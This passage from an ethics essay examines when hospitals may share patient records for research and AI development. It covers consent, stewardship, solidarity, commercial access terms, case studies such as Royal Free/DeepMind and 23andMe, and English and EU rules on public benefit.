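Ploug thinks a committee should never make this decision for patients, because it cannot know what each of them values. He would let people agree in advance to broad categories of research and ask to be consulted about others, an arrangement known as meta consent. He also cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because they worried about privacy. Ballantyne and Schaefer themselves regard the loss of public trust as the biggest obstacle to their plan. They have in mind care.data, an English scheme to collect family doctors' records, which collapsed after a public backlash. A leaflet about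 the scheme was supposed to reach 99% of British households, but fewer than a third of respondents to a BBC poll said they had received it.

Ploug is right about the limits of committees, but consent protects patients less than he suggests. A patient who refuses cannot stop a study from stigmatising people like her. Bak, Madai and colleagues (2022) point out in *You Can't Have AI Both Ways* that a model trained on people who consented can still be used to draw conclusions about people who did not. For most low-risk research, a well-publicised opt-out is probably the best compromise. It respects the people who mind most and spares researchers from tracing everybody else, though it introduces some bias.

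### Stewardship

David Larson and four colleagues at Stanford University start from the data holder. In *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they build on a 2013 article by Faden and colleagues, who held that everyone who takes part in a health system, including patients, has an obligation to help improve it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

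1. Doctors acquire clinical data to care for a patient, and once the data have served that purpose, it is fulfilled.
2. From then on, neither the patient nor the provider has full rights to control the data and profit from them.
3. The data can still help future patients.
4. So whoever holds the data should treat them as a public good and use them for the benefit of future patients.

Like the Ontario council, Larson and colleagues use "public good" to mean a shared resource. Hospitals would remove all patient identifiers before sharing the data. According to Clinical Research News' *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (2020), the framework calls for "wide" rather than public release, so only people who identify themselves and accept responsibility could use the data. Larson told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the article, that everyone who handles the data would take on the ethical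 obligations of the organisations that provide care. Faden and colleagues' framework includes an obligation to address health inequalities, according to Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA 2021, a Focus on the Ethics of AI in Radiology*. The fund would find these obligations hard to meet.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the data's purpose having been fulfilled. Ali's old records still mattered when his doctor prescribed the new drug, and for a patient with a chronic illness, the purpose may never be fulfilled. This problem is easy to fix, since research does not stop doctors from using the same record. The larger problem is that fulfilling a record's purpose does not settle who has the right to control it. A love letter has served its purpose once somebody has read it, but it does not then belong to the public. And if nobody had any rights over the data, anyone might be free to take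 and sell them, like fish in the open sea.

Patients told the hospital their symptoms in confidence because they were ill and needed help, and the hospital received that information to act on their behalf. A lawyer who learns a client's business plans may not trade on them without permission, even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, a hospital should not exploit what its patients told it unless they agree or the use serves patients. This is an argument against selling the data to the fund even if the sale harms no patient. A hospital that spends the fund's money on nurses can partly answer this argument, since patients then get something back.

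Basing the argument on a duty of confidence also avoids a dispute about property. Ballantyne and Schaefer regard records from public health systems as a public resource, partly because taxpayers paid to create them. Müller objects that if paying for data gave the payer a right to use them as it saw fit, technology companies that spend heavily to collect health data would have that right too. A duty of confidence comes from receiving information in confidence, so it applies to public and private hospitals alike, however much they spend on their databases.

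Stewardship also supports a duty to share, but one that falls on data holders. In *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases*, Mulshine and Pyenson (2026) cite Larson's framework in proposing a public utility for chest scans from lung cancer screening. They write that most AI tools for reading such images were trained or tested on only hundreds of them, often from one hospital, and that the high prices institutions charge give rich companies a huge advantage. A state law would require hospitals to let the utility run approved analyses on their scans, which would stay where they are. Kentucky alone might supply 25,000 scans a year. Legislators would still have to decide whether patients could refuse.

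Few health systems have gone that far. Rozenblit and colleagues have worked on stewardship for two decades. They write that its principles, such as accountability and transparency, still hold but "remain unoperationalized".

### Solidarity

People sometimes accept a cost for others because they see them as being in the same position. Hummel and Braun (2020), in *Just data?*, take their account of this from Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx, who define solidarity as "shared practices reflecting a collective commitment" to carry costs in order to assist others. The costs can be financial, social or emotional, and the people who carry them recognise that they resemble the others in at least one relevant respect. For health data, the argument might run as follows:

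1. Patients recognise other patients as like themselves.
2. For that reason, they accept a cost, such as some loss of privacy, so that researchers can help those patients.
3. An institution that receives data given in this spirit should use them as the givers intended.
4. So the institution may use the data only for the public good.

Whether solidarity also creates a duty to share health data is disputed. Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues (2018) report in *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* that Ruth Chadwick and Kåre Berg derived such a duty from solidarity, whereas Prainsack and Buyx hold that public benefit alone does not give anyone a duty to take part in research. Prainsack and Buyx seem to be right. Solidarity, as Hummel and Braun describe it, goes beyond the minimum that justice demands, and a patient who does only that minimum wrongs nobody.

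The argument suits a research collection whose donors volunteered. Hummel and Braun cite studies in which people who shared their genetic data hoped to help future patients, without claiming that most people think this way. The argument suits ordinary hospital records much less well, because most patients never decided to give anything, and a hospital cannot appeal to the solidarity of patients it did not ask.

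Later work by Prainsack and others on "data solidarity" relies less on patients' motives. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, part of a think tank network that advises the G20 governments, proposes that regulators judge each use of data by whether it creates significant public value. To qualify, a use must clearly benefit many people, society as a whole or future generations, and be unlikely to cause anyone undue harm. Governments would make such uses easier, set up bodies that people harmed by data use could turn to, and return some commercial profits to the public. An online questionnaire called PLUTO helps people assess the value of a particular use.

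Data solidarity is more permissive than the public-good condition. It would outlaw uses without significant public value only if they also posed unacceptable risks. The fund's purchase has little public value but perhaps little risk either, so a regulator could allow it and tax the profits. This serious alternative would spare data access bodies from investigating every harmless request that lacks public value. The best answer is that hardly any reuse of pseudonymised records is free of risk, and patients should not have to bear even a small risk for no public benefit.

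The arguments give different answers about the fund and the study of falls:

| Argument | Does it forbid the sale to the fund? | Does it require access for the study of falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | No | Yes, from patients who have benefited |
| Easy rescue | No | Yes, if the risk is small |
| Stewardship | Yes, unless patients agree | Yes, from the data holder |
| Solidarity | Yes, for data given to help others | No |
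| Data solidarity | Only if the risk is unacceptable | No, but governments should support it |

### Beneficial but unjust

Hummel and Braun welcome data sharing for the good it does, but warn that it can also undercut justice. They distinguish the good, which makes lives go well, from the right, meaning impartial standards of what people owe each other. For example, some neural networks can tell harmless moles from cancerous ones as well as dermatologists can. Most of the training pictures come from fair-skinned people, so the networks may work less well on darker skin. The people who shared those pictures did something generous and useful, but patients with dark skin may still fall further behind.

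Even accurate predictions can raise problems of justice. Hummel and Braun give an example from Germany, where people with an inherited clotting disorder, Factor V Leiden, were entitled to preventive drugs before they had any symptoms. Healthy people with BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast cancer, had no comparable entitlement. Once data show who is at risk, a health system has to decide whose risk it will pay to reduce, and it may treat similar risks differently without explaining why.

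A tool that detects skin cancer can satisfy all four arguments and still fail one group of patients. It can reciprocate earlier patients' contributions, save lives with little burden, come from a conscientious steward and express solidarity.

Hummel and Braun propose two remedies. Patients should be able to control their data, which includes knowing what others can infer from it and being able to withdraw it later. Regulators should also focus more on how a use of data affects people's lives and less on what kind of data it involves. These remedies may conflict, because withdrawals, like opt-outs, can leave distrustful groups missing from the data. Judging uses by their effects avoids that problem but gives individual patients less say.

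Bak and colleagues think governments have avoided this kind of choice. When they wrote, Finland included people's data in national health registries without requiring consent and controlled access through detailed security procedures. German researchers could usually reuse health data only with consent or after full anonymisation, and they seldom used the legal exemption for research in the public interest. Meanwhile, the German government had promised €3 billion for AI between 2020 and 2025. Bak and colleagues argue that it is unethical to spend heavily on medical AI while withholding the data it needs, because this wastes public money.

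That is a good argument for consistency but not for sharing, because a government could also avoid the waste by spending less on AI and more on treatments that already work. People disagree about how much privacy and access are each worth, so Bak and colleagues take no side and want patients, clinicians and researchers to settle the matter through a fair procedure. Their model is accountability for reasonableness, associated with the philosopher Norman Daniels, under which decision-makers must publish their reasons and let people challenge them. Müller similarly wants citizens to discuss which AI projects deserve support and to take responsibility for those they choose.

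A fair procedure is a good way to decide how much privacy risk a country will accept, because reasonable people disagree about it. It is less reliable at securing justice, because a majority could deliberate openly, hear every objection and still approve a tool that works badly for a small minority. Public deliberation is therefore better suited to applying the two conditions than to replacing them.

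### The most defensible version

Only a modest duty to share remains. Data holders should make records available for low-risk research that is likely to prevent serious harm. Patients have a good reason to allow this, which is stronger if they have gained from such research and weaker if the health system has shut them out. But they do no wrong by refusing, and in most cases they should be able to opt out without saying why. Overriding a refusal requires a pressing need, such as controlling an outbreak of a dangerous infection, and the general usefulness of complete data is not enough.

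The limit on use is easier to defend if it applies only to uses that patients have not specifically agreed to. Such uses nearly always carry some risk to the patients, who gave their information because they needed treatment. It is unfair to expose them to even a small risk, without asking, just so that somebody else can profit. This argument does not depend on patients being grateful or owning their records, and it rules out the sale to the fund but not the study of falls.

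A well-informed patient's decision to sell her own data to the fund is mostly her business. It raises a question of fairness to others if the data reveal something about her relatives or let the buyer draw conclusions about people like her. It is also troubling if she sells only because she is poor. The public-good condition is too strict if it forbids every such sale.

The claim that best withstands the objections is therefore narrower than the one that covers all secondary use. A data holder may allow a use that patients have not specifically agreed to only if three things are true:

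- The use is reasonably likely to benefit people other than the data user.
- The benefit is large enough to justify the risk to each group in the records, and not just the average risk.
- The people whose records made the benefit possible are not shut out of it.

The anti-inequity condition applies as well, however large the benefit.

Someone who never benefits from a study has not necessarily been shut out of its benefits. A healthy woman whose record serves as a comparison in a study of a rare disease will probably never need the resulting treatment, but she has no complaint as long as she could get it if she did. A patient who could never afford the treatment does have a complaint, even if the study saves many lives.

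## Companies, profit and the sharing of benefits

If a company develops a treatment from patients' records and then charges more than some of those patients can pay, it denies them a benefit they helped make possible. This is one reason many people doubt that a company's use of health records can serve the public good.

Profit alone does not rule a use out, since a model that prevents broken hips benefits patients even if a company makes a fortune from it. But the need for profit also gives a company reasons to develop products only for patients who can pay, to hide disappointing results and to charge as much as it can. Universities may hide results too, though they usually have less to gain from it. Whether a profit-making use meets the condition therefore depends largely on the terms on which the company gets the data.

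### What each side can claim

Winkler, Jungkunz and colleagues (2023), in *Patient data for commercial companies*, try to work out fair terms for companies to use data from publicly funded healthcare in medical research. They start from John Rawls's liberalism, in which people have equal basic liberties and a duty to support the institutions that protect those liberties. Two of the five authors receive government grants through the German Medical Informatics Initiative, which collects hospital data and allows companies access in principle. These two have declared no industry funding, but they work on a project that needs the public to accept such access.

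Patients have the strongest claims in this framework. They can expect confidentiality, a choice about whether companies use their data, representatives on the committees that grant access, and compensation if the use harms them. Winkler and colleagues doubt that patients can also claim a share of the profits, because patients do almost no extra work and a company has to do much more before the data yield a product. Each patient does make a small contribution that the product depends on, but Winkler and colleagues argue that the data should be a public resource because the public paid for the health system that produced them. Müller's objection to Ballantyne and Schaefer, that paying for data does not obviously give the payer a right to them, also applies here.

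Companies have a right to choose what they research without interference, but this right does not entitle them to anyone's records. They may seek profits, within limits that protect the benefit to society. They can also demand access on the same terms as their competitors, which rules out exclusive deals.

The public can expect better health and some return to the health system, such as new knowledge, reasonably priced products or fees. The public also has an interest in competition, and Winkler and colleagues warn that giving patient data to companies like Amazon and Alphabet could reinforce monopolies. They see only a weak argument for favouring national companies, because the same data can serve any number of users.

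Winkler and colleagues reject the idea that doctors and hospitals own the data because they recorded them. They argue that technicians, laboratory staff and taxpayers contributed too, and that such ownership conflicts with patients' control over the data. Hospitals can, however, claim payment for the additional work of making records usable for research.

Companies should get access, on this view, only under certain conditions:

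- The research aims to improve health or healthcare, which excludes marketing.
- The company returns something to the health system and documents it publicly.
- The health system that supplied the data gets preferential access to the products, at prices that do not threaten its finances.
- Patients can accept or refuse use by companies separately from other research.
- The company answers for the security of the data, and the people affected have a say in how the arrangement runs.

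If a company meets these conditions, the public can expect hospitals to cooperate, provided somebody pays for their extra work, but it cannot require patients to cooperate. This fits the modest duty to share data defended earlier, which falls mainly on data holders such as hospitals.

The limit on prices would be hard to enforce. Winkler and colleagues suggest that companies register their research publicly and disclose, when negotiating a price, how far they relied on patient data. A company that overcharged would temporarily lose access to further data. They advise against legal sanctions because they expect moral pressure and concern for reputation to be enough. This seems optimistic, since a company that has already trained its model may not need the data again, and few hospitals buying software will know whose records were used to develop it.

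Giving patients a separate choice about companies also has a drawback. In a representative German study that Winkler and colleagues cite, 97% of people would support academic research with their data, but only 17% would support commercial research. A model trained on data from that 17% might work badly for everyone else. A separate opt-out would lose fewer records than a separate opt-in, although it protects only the patients who know about it.

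### Why not keep companies out?

The case for a ban is that no conditions will hold for long. A company's directors answer to its owners and know far more than an access body does about what the data are worth and whether the product works. The public may pay twice, first for the care that produced the records and then for the product. If the company misuses the data, nobody can reliably get every copy back, as the Medicaid transfers showed. *Social licence for uses of health data*, by Burt, Cumyn and colleagues, reports much the same argument from some of the patient and public advisers in a Canadian project. They thought companies were more dangerous than other users because companies exist primarily to make profits, and harm to patients could not be undone.

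The usual reply is that health systems cannot develop most products alone. In *The ethical challenges of artificial intelligence-driven digital pathology*, McKay, Williams and colleagues (2022) point out that large technology companies have the engineering expertise and resources to support AI research at scale. McKay and colleagues helped to set up a pathology network in northern England that has industry partners, so they have a stake in such partnerships. In *Medical Imaging Data Calls for a Thoughtful and Collaborative Approach*, Lutz de Araujo, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that restrictive policies could deprive researchers of the large datasets they need. Their commercial ties are closer, since several of them work at Segmed, which supplies imaging data to developers, or at Microsoft. Their conditions for sharing are sensible (a low risk of re-identification, a healthcare purpose and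 a benefit to society, among others), but they do not include a fair price or any return to the health system.

The reply is convincing for drugs, because hardly any hospital could pay for the trials and factories a new medicine requires. It is less convincing for software. In one study, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three alternative risk models on a single hospital's data. Selling and supporting such a model in a hundred hospitals takes more money and staff than most health systems can spare, but an access body could still reasonably ask an applicant why a public team could not do the work.

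Even when a company is necessary, it seldom needs its own copy of the records. In an arrangement described by Winkler and colleagues, the company sends its algorithm to the hospital, which runs it on the data and returns only aggregated results. This removes much of the danger of lost copies but does not address prices. A total ban would therefore give up too much, at least where the hospital keeps the records and the company could not get the same result without them.

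### What the public accepts

Surveys cannot settle whether commercial use is fair, but if a health system ignores public opinion, more patients may opt out and patients may be less candid. Researchers often say that uses with public support have a "social licence", which a legal use may still lack.

Burt and colleagues worked with 20 experienced patient and public advisers in Canada, ten French-speaking and ten English-speaking, who also co-authored the report. After hours of discussion and weeks of reflection, all 20 accepted the use of health data by university researchers to understand disease, and by governments and hospitals to improve care. They also all rejected any use with no patient, public or societal benefit. The advisers thus unanimously supported a form of the public-good condition, but they were a small group who already knew a good deal about health data.

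The advisers disagreed about companies using the data. Some thought the public would get the full benefit only if companies could use it, provided they did not use it for marketing or exploit the people it describes. Others thought the risks unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so no set of terms for companies is likely to satisfy everyone. The advisers listed 85 essential requirements for social licence. According to an article in The Conversation by members of the project team, 38 of these were each considered essential by only one person.

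British research has found more agreement, partly because it asked a different question. Between summer 2019 and January 2020, the research firm Hopkins Van Mil held discussions with 30 patient representatives, ran citizens' juries with 60 people in London, Leeds and Taunton, and surveyed 2,095 people (*What do people think about 'fair' uses of data*). Understanding Patient Data, which commissioned the work with NHS England, reports that 81% of those surveyed thought the benefits of partnerships should go to the whole NHS. But 63% had not known that the NHS gave third parties access to data. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness* records that the organisers told jurors they were discussing how partnerships should operate, not whether they should exist. The juries are therefore better evidence about fair terms than about whether people want companies involved.

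NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) was a larger exercise. It included three days of workshops for 120 people, interviews and small groups for 88 people whom such exercises often miss, and a survey of 4,007 adults in England. Of those surveyed, 62% were comfortable with the NHS charging for access, but 30% thought it wrong for the NHS to make money this way. When respondents were not told where the money would go, 58% accepted a small surplus and 38% a large one. Both figures rose when they were told that the NHS would keep the surplus.

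People in the workshops mostly came to support charging, provided all the money went back to the NHS and the government did not use it as an excuse to cut funding. They preferred other returns, such as early access to new treatments, although some thought it unfair for England to get drugs before poorer countries. Transgender people and sex workers were more sceptical because they felt earlier research had led to policies that discriminated against them. The workshops probably overstate support among people who have never thought about the subject, since NHS specialists gave the presentations and participants had already discussed the safeguards at length.

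The newest survey is less encouraging for companies. *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that about half of the 1,279 UK adults polled by Understanding Patient Data in May 2026 supported NHS partnerships with universities. Support was 42% for partnerships with pharmaceutical companies, down from 48% earlier in the year, and 35% for those with technology companies. These figures partly reflect how people react to the word "companies". Winkler and colleagues cite a 2017 British survey in which 44% of those unwilling to share data with companies still agreed that companies should do the research if it would not otherwise happen. Many people who dislike commercial use seem willing to accept it in return for something they want, so they need to know what they will get.

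### One deal on five sets of terms

Suppose an Ontario hospital lets a company train its falls model on 300,000 patients' records. Preparing the records costs the hospital $200,000. If the model works, 100 hospitals, including this one, will each pay $40,000 a year for it for five years, which comes to $20 million. If it fails, nobody will buy it. The hospital could ask for any of the following:

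- an access fee of $500,000, payable at the start
- a royalty of 3% on sales
- a free licence to use the model for five years
- 2% of the company's shares, which will be worth $600,000 if the model works and nothing if it fails
- open publication of the model, so that any hospital can use it without paying

The table shows the hospital's gain after the cost of preparing the records, with a free licence valued at the $200,000 the hospital would otherwise have paid.

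| Terms | If the model works | If it fails | Who gains most | How it could widen an inequity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access fee | +$300,000 | +$300,000 | The hospital | Charities and small teams cannot afford the data |
| Royalty | +$400,000 | −$200,000 | The hospital and the company | The hospital profits from high prices elsewhere |
| Free licence | $0 | −$200,000 | The hospital's own patients | Hospitals with no data to trade pay full price |
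| Shares | +$400,000 | −$200,000 | The hospital and other shareholders | A loss takes money from patient care |
| Open publication | $0 | −$200,000 | Every hospital able to run the model | Poorer hospitals may lack the staff to run it |

The fee is the safest choice because the hospital keeps it whatever happens. NHS England's *A guide to effective NHS data partnerships* (2023) warns that partnerships rarely generate financial value. If the model had one chance in ten of working, the royalty would have to be 25% of sales to match the fee on average. A company probably wouldn't agree to that, but it might also refuse to pay $500,000 for a model that is so likely to fail.

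A high fee would also exclude a university team that wanted to build the same model and give it away. NHS England's *Value Sharing Framework for NHS data partnerships* (2023) addresses this by tying the charge to the use of the data rather than the type of user. It recommends charging the full cost of services for commercial uses and only the additional cost for others, so a university that planned to sell the model would pay as much as a company. This is fairer than a blanket discount for universities, because they also sell products.

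A new company pays no royalty until it has sales. Here the royalty would bring in $600,000, or $2 for each patient in the records, so patients would lose little in practice if they were denied a share of the profits, as Winkler and colleagues propose. The money would do more good if the province spent it on preventing falls in places that cannot afford the model.

Free licences tend to reward hospitals that already have good data. Under its partnership with DeepMind, Google's AI company, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London got five years of free access to services that other NHS trusts had to pay for, according to a Foundation for Science and Technology (2019) summary of a talk by the digital health specialist Saira Ghafur. In the Ontario deal, the hospital could ask the company to give the free licence to a rural hospital that could never have bought the model. This would cost the company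 very little, because it would lose no sale, and the model would reach patients like Ali.

Shares give a hospital the same return as the royalty in this example, but their value depends on how the whole company performs. Several English trusts learned this from Sensyne Health, an Oxford AI company that gave them shares in return for access to de-identified records. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Ethical application of AI aims to improve patient care and treatment* reports that the trust received 2.6% of the company, which brought the trusts' combined stake to 16.2%. The trust also negotiated a royalty and up to £350,000 a year for information technology.

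Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer's Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022) reported that Sensyne's shares fell by as much as 89% in April 2022 after it agreed a rescue with its lenders. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 UK hospitals lost nearly $18M when AI startup collapsed* put the losses at about $11.1 million for Oxford's university and hospital together and about $6.5 million for Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2022) urged the trusts to end their agreements. Tech Monitor reported that the group feared the records could be linked to individual patients and might now be sold on, although Sensyne described them as anonymised.

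Shares also create a conflict of interest, even when the company does well. A hospital that owns part of a company has a financial reason to approve the company's next data request and overlook its mistakes. A fee paid in advance creates much less conflict because the hospital's income does not depend on the product's sales.

Open publication is worth the same to the hospital as the free licence, and 99 other hospitals also get that benefit. It would be the best of the five options if someone else paid for the work. A company that expects no licence income has little reason to develop the model, so open publication suits publicly funded projects and companies that can earn money from installing and maintaining the software. A company that sells its model could at least publish how well the model performs for each group of patients, because other hospitals need that information whichever option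 is chosen.

Who can use the model matters more for the anti-inequity condition than how much the hospital earns. A reasonable deal would include a modest fee to cover the hospital's costs, free or cheap licences for the poorest hospitals, and publication of the results. The hospital would make less money than it might from a royalty or shares, but it would take no financial risk and more patients would benefit.

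### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to build and test Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury. The trust did not ask the patients. As Winkler and colleagues note, the public came to see the arrangement as a violation of privacy rights and data protection law, and in 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken that law.

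The deal meets Winkler and colleagues' condition about purpose, because kidney injuries kill many people and earlier warnings might prevent some of these deaths. The health system also got something in return, because the trust could initially use the app for free. The actual benefit is less clear. Connell and colleagues' 2019 evaluation of the app found that doctors recognised kidney injuries sooner, but that patients' kidneys were no more likely to recover than at a comparison hospital. An access body could not have known this in advance, so the expected benefit might still have justified a trial.

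The arrangement fails on almost everything else. Patients had no separate choice about whether a company could use their records, and no one represented them in the decision. Most of the 1.6 million patients had no kidney injury. The trust argued that the app supported direct care, for which doctors can assume consent. The National Data Guardian replied that the trust had transferred the records to test the app, which is a secondary use. A test could probably have used far fewer records, with names removed.

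Most of Winkler and colleagues' conditions fall on companies, but here the regulator held the hospital responsible. DeepMind could not have received the records if the hospital had refused to send them. The framework would be stronger if it set out what a hospital must do before agreeing to a deal, such as publishing the contract and explaining why the company needs each kind of data. A hospital may be tempted to skip these steps when an app is free, because nobody has to approve the spending.

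### The sale of 23andMe

The American company 23andMe sold DNA tests to about 15 million people, many of whom agreed to let it use their data for research. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron won an initial auction with a $256 million bid, but a nonprofit founded by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki then offered $305 million. A judge approved the sale to the nonprofit in June over the objections of several states. The buyer promised to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

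Winkler and colleagues wrote about data from public healthcare, so only part of their framework applies here. Taxpayers did not pay for the customers' data and can hardly claim a return on them. The customers have a stronger claim than hospital patients, because they bought the tests, sent in their saliva and often answered long questionnaires about their health. If effort can earn a share of the profits, they deserved a share more than Ali does, but the proceeds of a bankruptcy sale go first to creditors.

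23andMe had also broken the condition against exclusive access well before the company failed. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe and became its exclusive partner, for four years, in finding drug targets. GSK may have developed useful treatments from the data, but other companies could not use the same data to try to develop better ones.

The framework provides reasons both for and against the sale itself. Research remained one of the purposes, and a nonprofit has less reason than most buyers to exploit the data. However, customers had chosen to trust one company and found their data for sale to the highest bidder. They could delete their data, but only if they heard about the sale and acted, and deletion could not undo research that had already used the data. Their relatives, who share much of their DNA, had no say.

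A company's concern for its reputation also offers little protection in a bankruptcy, because the company is about to disappear and its managers have to raise money for creditors. Safeguards therefore have to be in place before the company fails. NHS England's guide tells hospitals to require a failed partner to return or destroy the data, and notes that a hospital using a secure data environment can cut off access. 23andMe's customers had no such protection, because the company held the data itself. A law could require fresh consent before anyone sells genetic data in a bankruptcy, although this would leave less money for creditors.

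### A public utility for lung scans

Another approach is to stop companies from controlling the data. Mulshine and Pyenson propose a public utility for lung-screening images. A central hub would send a researcher's software to the hospitals that hold the scans, and the hospitals would return only the results. The state would set the rules and fees for access, and might fund the utility through a tax on healthcare providers.

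The case for a permanent utility is partly technical. A large American trial made 48,547 chest scans available for open research, but it began collecting them in 2002 on scanners that are now outdated, which makes them obsolete for many studies. Whenever scanners change, developers have to test their software again on new images. Mulshine and Pyenson argue that private companies have little incentive to share their collections or to update their tools after launch. In a state the size of New York, a utility would receive more than 100,000 new scans a year, along with records of what later happened to the patients. Researchers could use them to look for early signs of heart disease and emphysema as well as cancer.

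Pyenson works at a healthcare analytics consultancy, which might benefit from easier access to such data. The proposal would also help universities and small companies, which cannot pay what big institutions now charge for images. It would prevent exclusive deals, and a company that went bankrupt would have no patient records to sell.

However, the scans would represent only people who attend screening, who tend to be healthier than those who do not. Mulshine and Pyenson acknowledge this and say the images must come from all parts of society, but people without a regular doctor are unlikely to be screened just because a utility exists. A state could use some of the access fees to bring screening to them, which would improve the data and their care.

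The proposal also does not specify what companies may charge for their products. A company could train its software on every scan in Kentucky and then sell it at a price that the state's rural hospitals cannot afford. Because the utility would control access for every developer, it could require affordable licences for those hospitals as a term of use. A single hospital that insisted on this might lose the deal to another hospital, but a company that needed the whole state's scans could get them only from the utility.

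## How public bodies apply the two conditions

A state that built such a utility would still have to decide whose software to run. England and the European Union each have rules for such decisions, but neither applies the two conditions exactly as defended above. In England, decision-makers weigh the public benefit of a use against its risks, including inequality. The European regulation lists permitted purposes and prohibited uses, and requires approval of any application that meets its criteria.

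### England's guidance on public benefit

The English test comes from the National Data Guardian's *What do we mean by public benefit?* (2022), which covers the use of health and social care data without consent for anything beyond a person's own care. It applies to pseudonymised records as well as named ones. It is guidance, not law, and adds no approval step. National bodies such as the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on using confidential patient information without consent, already have their own ways of judging public benefit, so the guidance may be most useful to organisations that make these decisions outside the national processes.

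The National Data Guardian's *Putting Good into Practice* (2021) describes the discussions with more than 100 members of the public that led to the definition. Hopkins Van Mil, which also ran the citizens' juries on NHS partnerships, ran these discussions. Participants took a generous view of what counts as a benefit, accepting exploratory research and gains that might take a long time to arrive, as long as the use had a clear purpose. They did not want reviewers to be so cautious that they blocked useful work, but they insisted on seeing how reviewers reached their decisions, for example through published minutes. Discussions with a group this size can show what people find reasonable after thinking about it, but not how many people in England would agree.

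Public benefit, on the resulting definition, means that some "net good" goes to the public. In practice an evaluator has four questions to answer:

1. Does the applicant intend to benefit the public, or a section of it?
2. What good could the use do?
3. What are the risks, and how far can the applicant reduce them?
4. Does the benefit justify the risk that remains?

The first question draws on English charity law. Even research on a rare disease can pass it. A benefit to the NHS also counts, because patients gain indirectly when services improve. A use fails if its only benefit is a company's profit. A company may profit if the public benefits too, but it must show that its gain is proportionate.

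The investment fund's request for prescribing data to predict a drug company's sales would therefore fail, unless the hospital argued that the fund's payment was itself a benefit to the NHS. This argument would be weak, because the guidance's examples of benefits are better services and better knowledge, but the wording does not exclude it. An evaluator who accepted it could approve almost any sale at a high enough price.

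For the second question, the benefit must be identifiable but need not be measurable. Understanding a population's needs, checking the quality of care and allocating money according to need all count. So does simply producing knowledge. This breadth suits research because nobody can promise its results, but it also means that nearly all competent applicants can find a benefit that qualifies.

Evaluators therefore spend most of their effort on the questions about risk. They consider how likely and how serious each risk is, and always ask whether there is a lower-risk way of doing the same thing. Loss of privacy is the obvious risk. Patients might also avoid care or be less frank with their doctors, as happened in the Medicaid case if the states are right, and somebody might use the results against the public interest. Evaluators also have to consider the risks of not using the data.

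Planning that improves "equity of access, experience and outcomes" counts as a benefit. When assessing risks, the evaluator asks whether the use could create or worsen inequalities, or lead to unlawful discrimination against particular communities. This test is very close to the anti-inequity condition, but a use that carries such a risk may still go ahead if the applicant reduces the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" and the benefit justifies the remaining risk.

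This departs from the anti-inequity condition less than it seems to. The condition is most defensible if it forbids only inequities that the user could reasonably have avoided, and an applicant who has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable has more or less avoided those. The guidance and the condition differ when an applicant could have done more. The use is then unfair under the condition, however much good it does, whereas the guidance implies that the evaluator ought to insist on the improvement but does not require the project to stop if the applicant refuses.

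The guidance's case studies are more worrying than its wording. In one, 17 councils combine data on 25,000 users of social care to predict how many people will need support and what it will cost. The imagined evaluators find only one risk, to privacy. But the records leave out people who need social care and have never received it, so a forecast based on this data could direct money away from the places with the most unmet need. In the other, a company uses the records of 15 million hospital inpatients to test a tool that sorts patients by risk to help doctors choose their treatment. The evaluators worry about privacy, public trust, the price of the tool and whether it will work. They don't consider whether it sorts some groups of patients wrongly, although the American cost algorithm was the same kind of software and *Science* had published the study of it three years earlier. If the guidance's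 own examples leave out its question about inequality, a busy committee may not use it either.

### The European lists

The European regulation gives an access body much less to weigh. Article 53 of the adopted text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), lists six purposes for which an access body may grant access. Three (protecting public health, supporting policymakers and regulators, and producing official statistics) are open only to public bodies and those working for them. Anyone may apply for the other three, which are teaching, scientific research and improving care.

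AI training counts as scientific research, which includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards of quality and safety in healthcare, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit "end-users", which include health administrators as well as patients and doctors, so a model that only helped administrators fill beds might qualify.

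Article 54 prohibits a user from doing any of the following with the data:

- taking decisions that harm a person or group, where the effects are legal, social, economic or similarly significant
- deciding on job offers, or offering people worse terms for insurance, credit or other services
- advertising or marketing
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco, weapons or anything designed to be addictive
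- anything that conflicts with ethical provisions in national law

A user who breaks these rules can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The access body can also withdraw the permit and exclude the user from the system for up to five years. The English guidance has no penalties of its own, though a data holder can cut off access.

Under the regulation, the access body assesses the public good by checking whether a project's purpose is on the regulation's list. Applicants must explain the benefit they expect, but the regulation does not tell the access body to judge whether that benefit is large enough to justify the risk to patients. The access body "shall grant access" if the purpose is listed, the data are necessary and proportionate, the applicant is qualified, and the safeguards and legal basis are adequate, subject to a few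 further checks such as national security. This makes decisions more predictable, which addresses the main complaint against broad notions of public interest. It also leaves the access body little room to refuse a lawful, safe project that would bring almost no benefit.

Some of the later duties do more for the public good than the list of purposes does. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, though an access body can extend this deadline. This duty would have applied to the university team that found a drug caused falls and never told anyone. Access bodies must publish each application soon after it arrives, and each permit or refusal within 30 working days. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of providing the data, which rules out charging a royalty or taking shares in exchange for a permit. A country that wants a return from companies will have to get it another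 way.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. Opting out does not affect permits that have already been issued. A permit can last ten years and be extended once by up to ten more, so a patient who opts out just after a permit is issued may stay in the dataset for up to 20 years. Governments may make exceptions to the opt-out for public bodies and those acting for them, but not for companies working for themselves. These exceptions apply only if the data are not available in time by other means.

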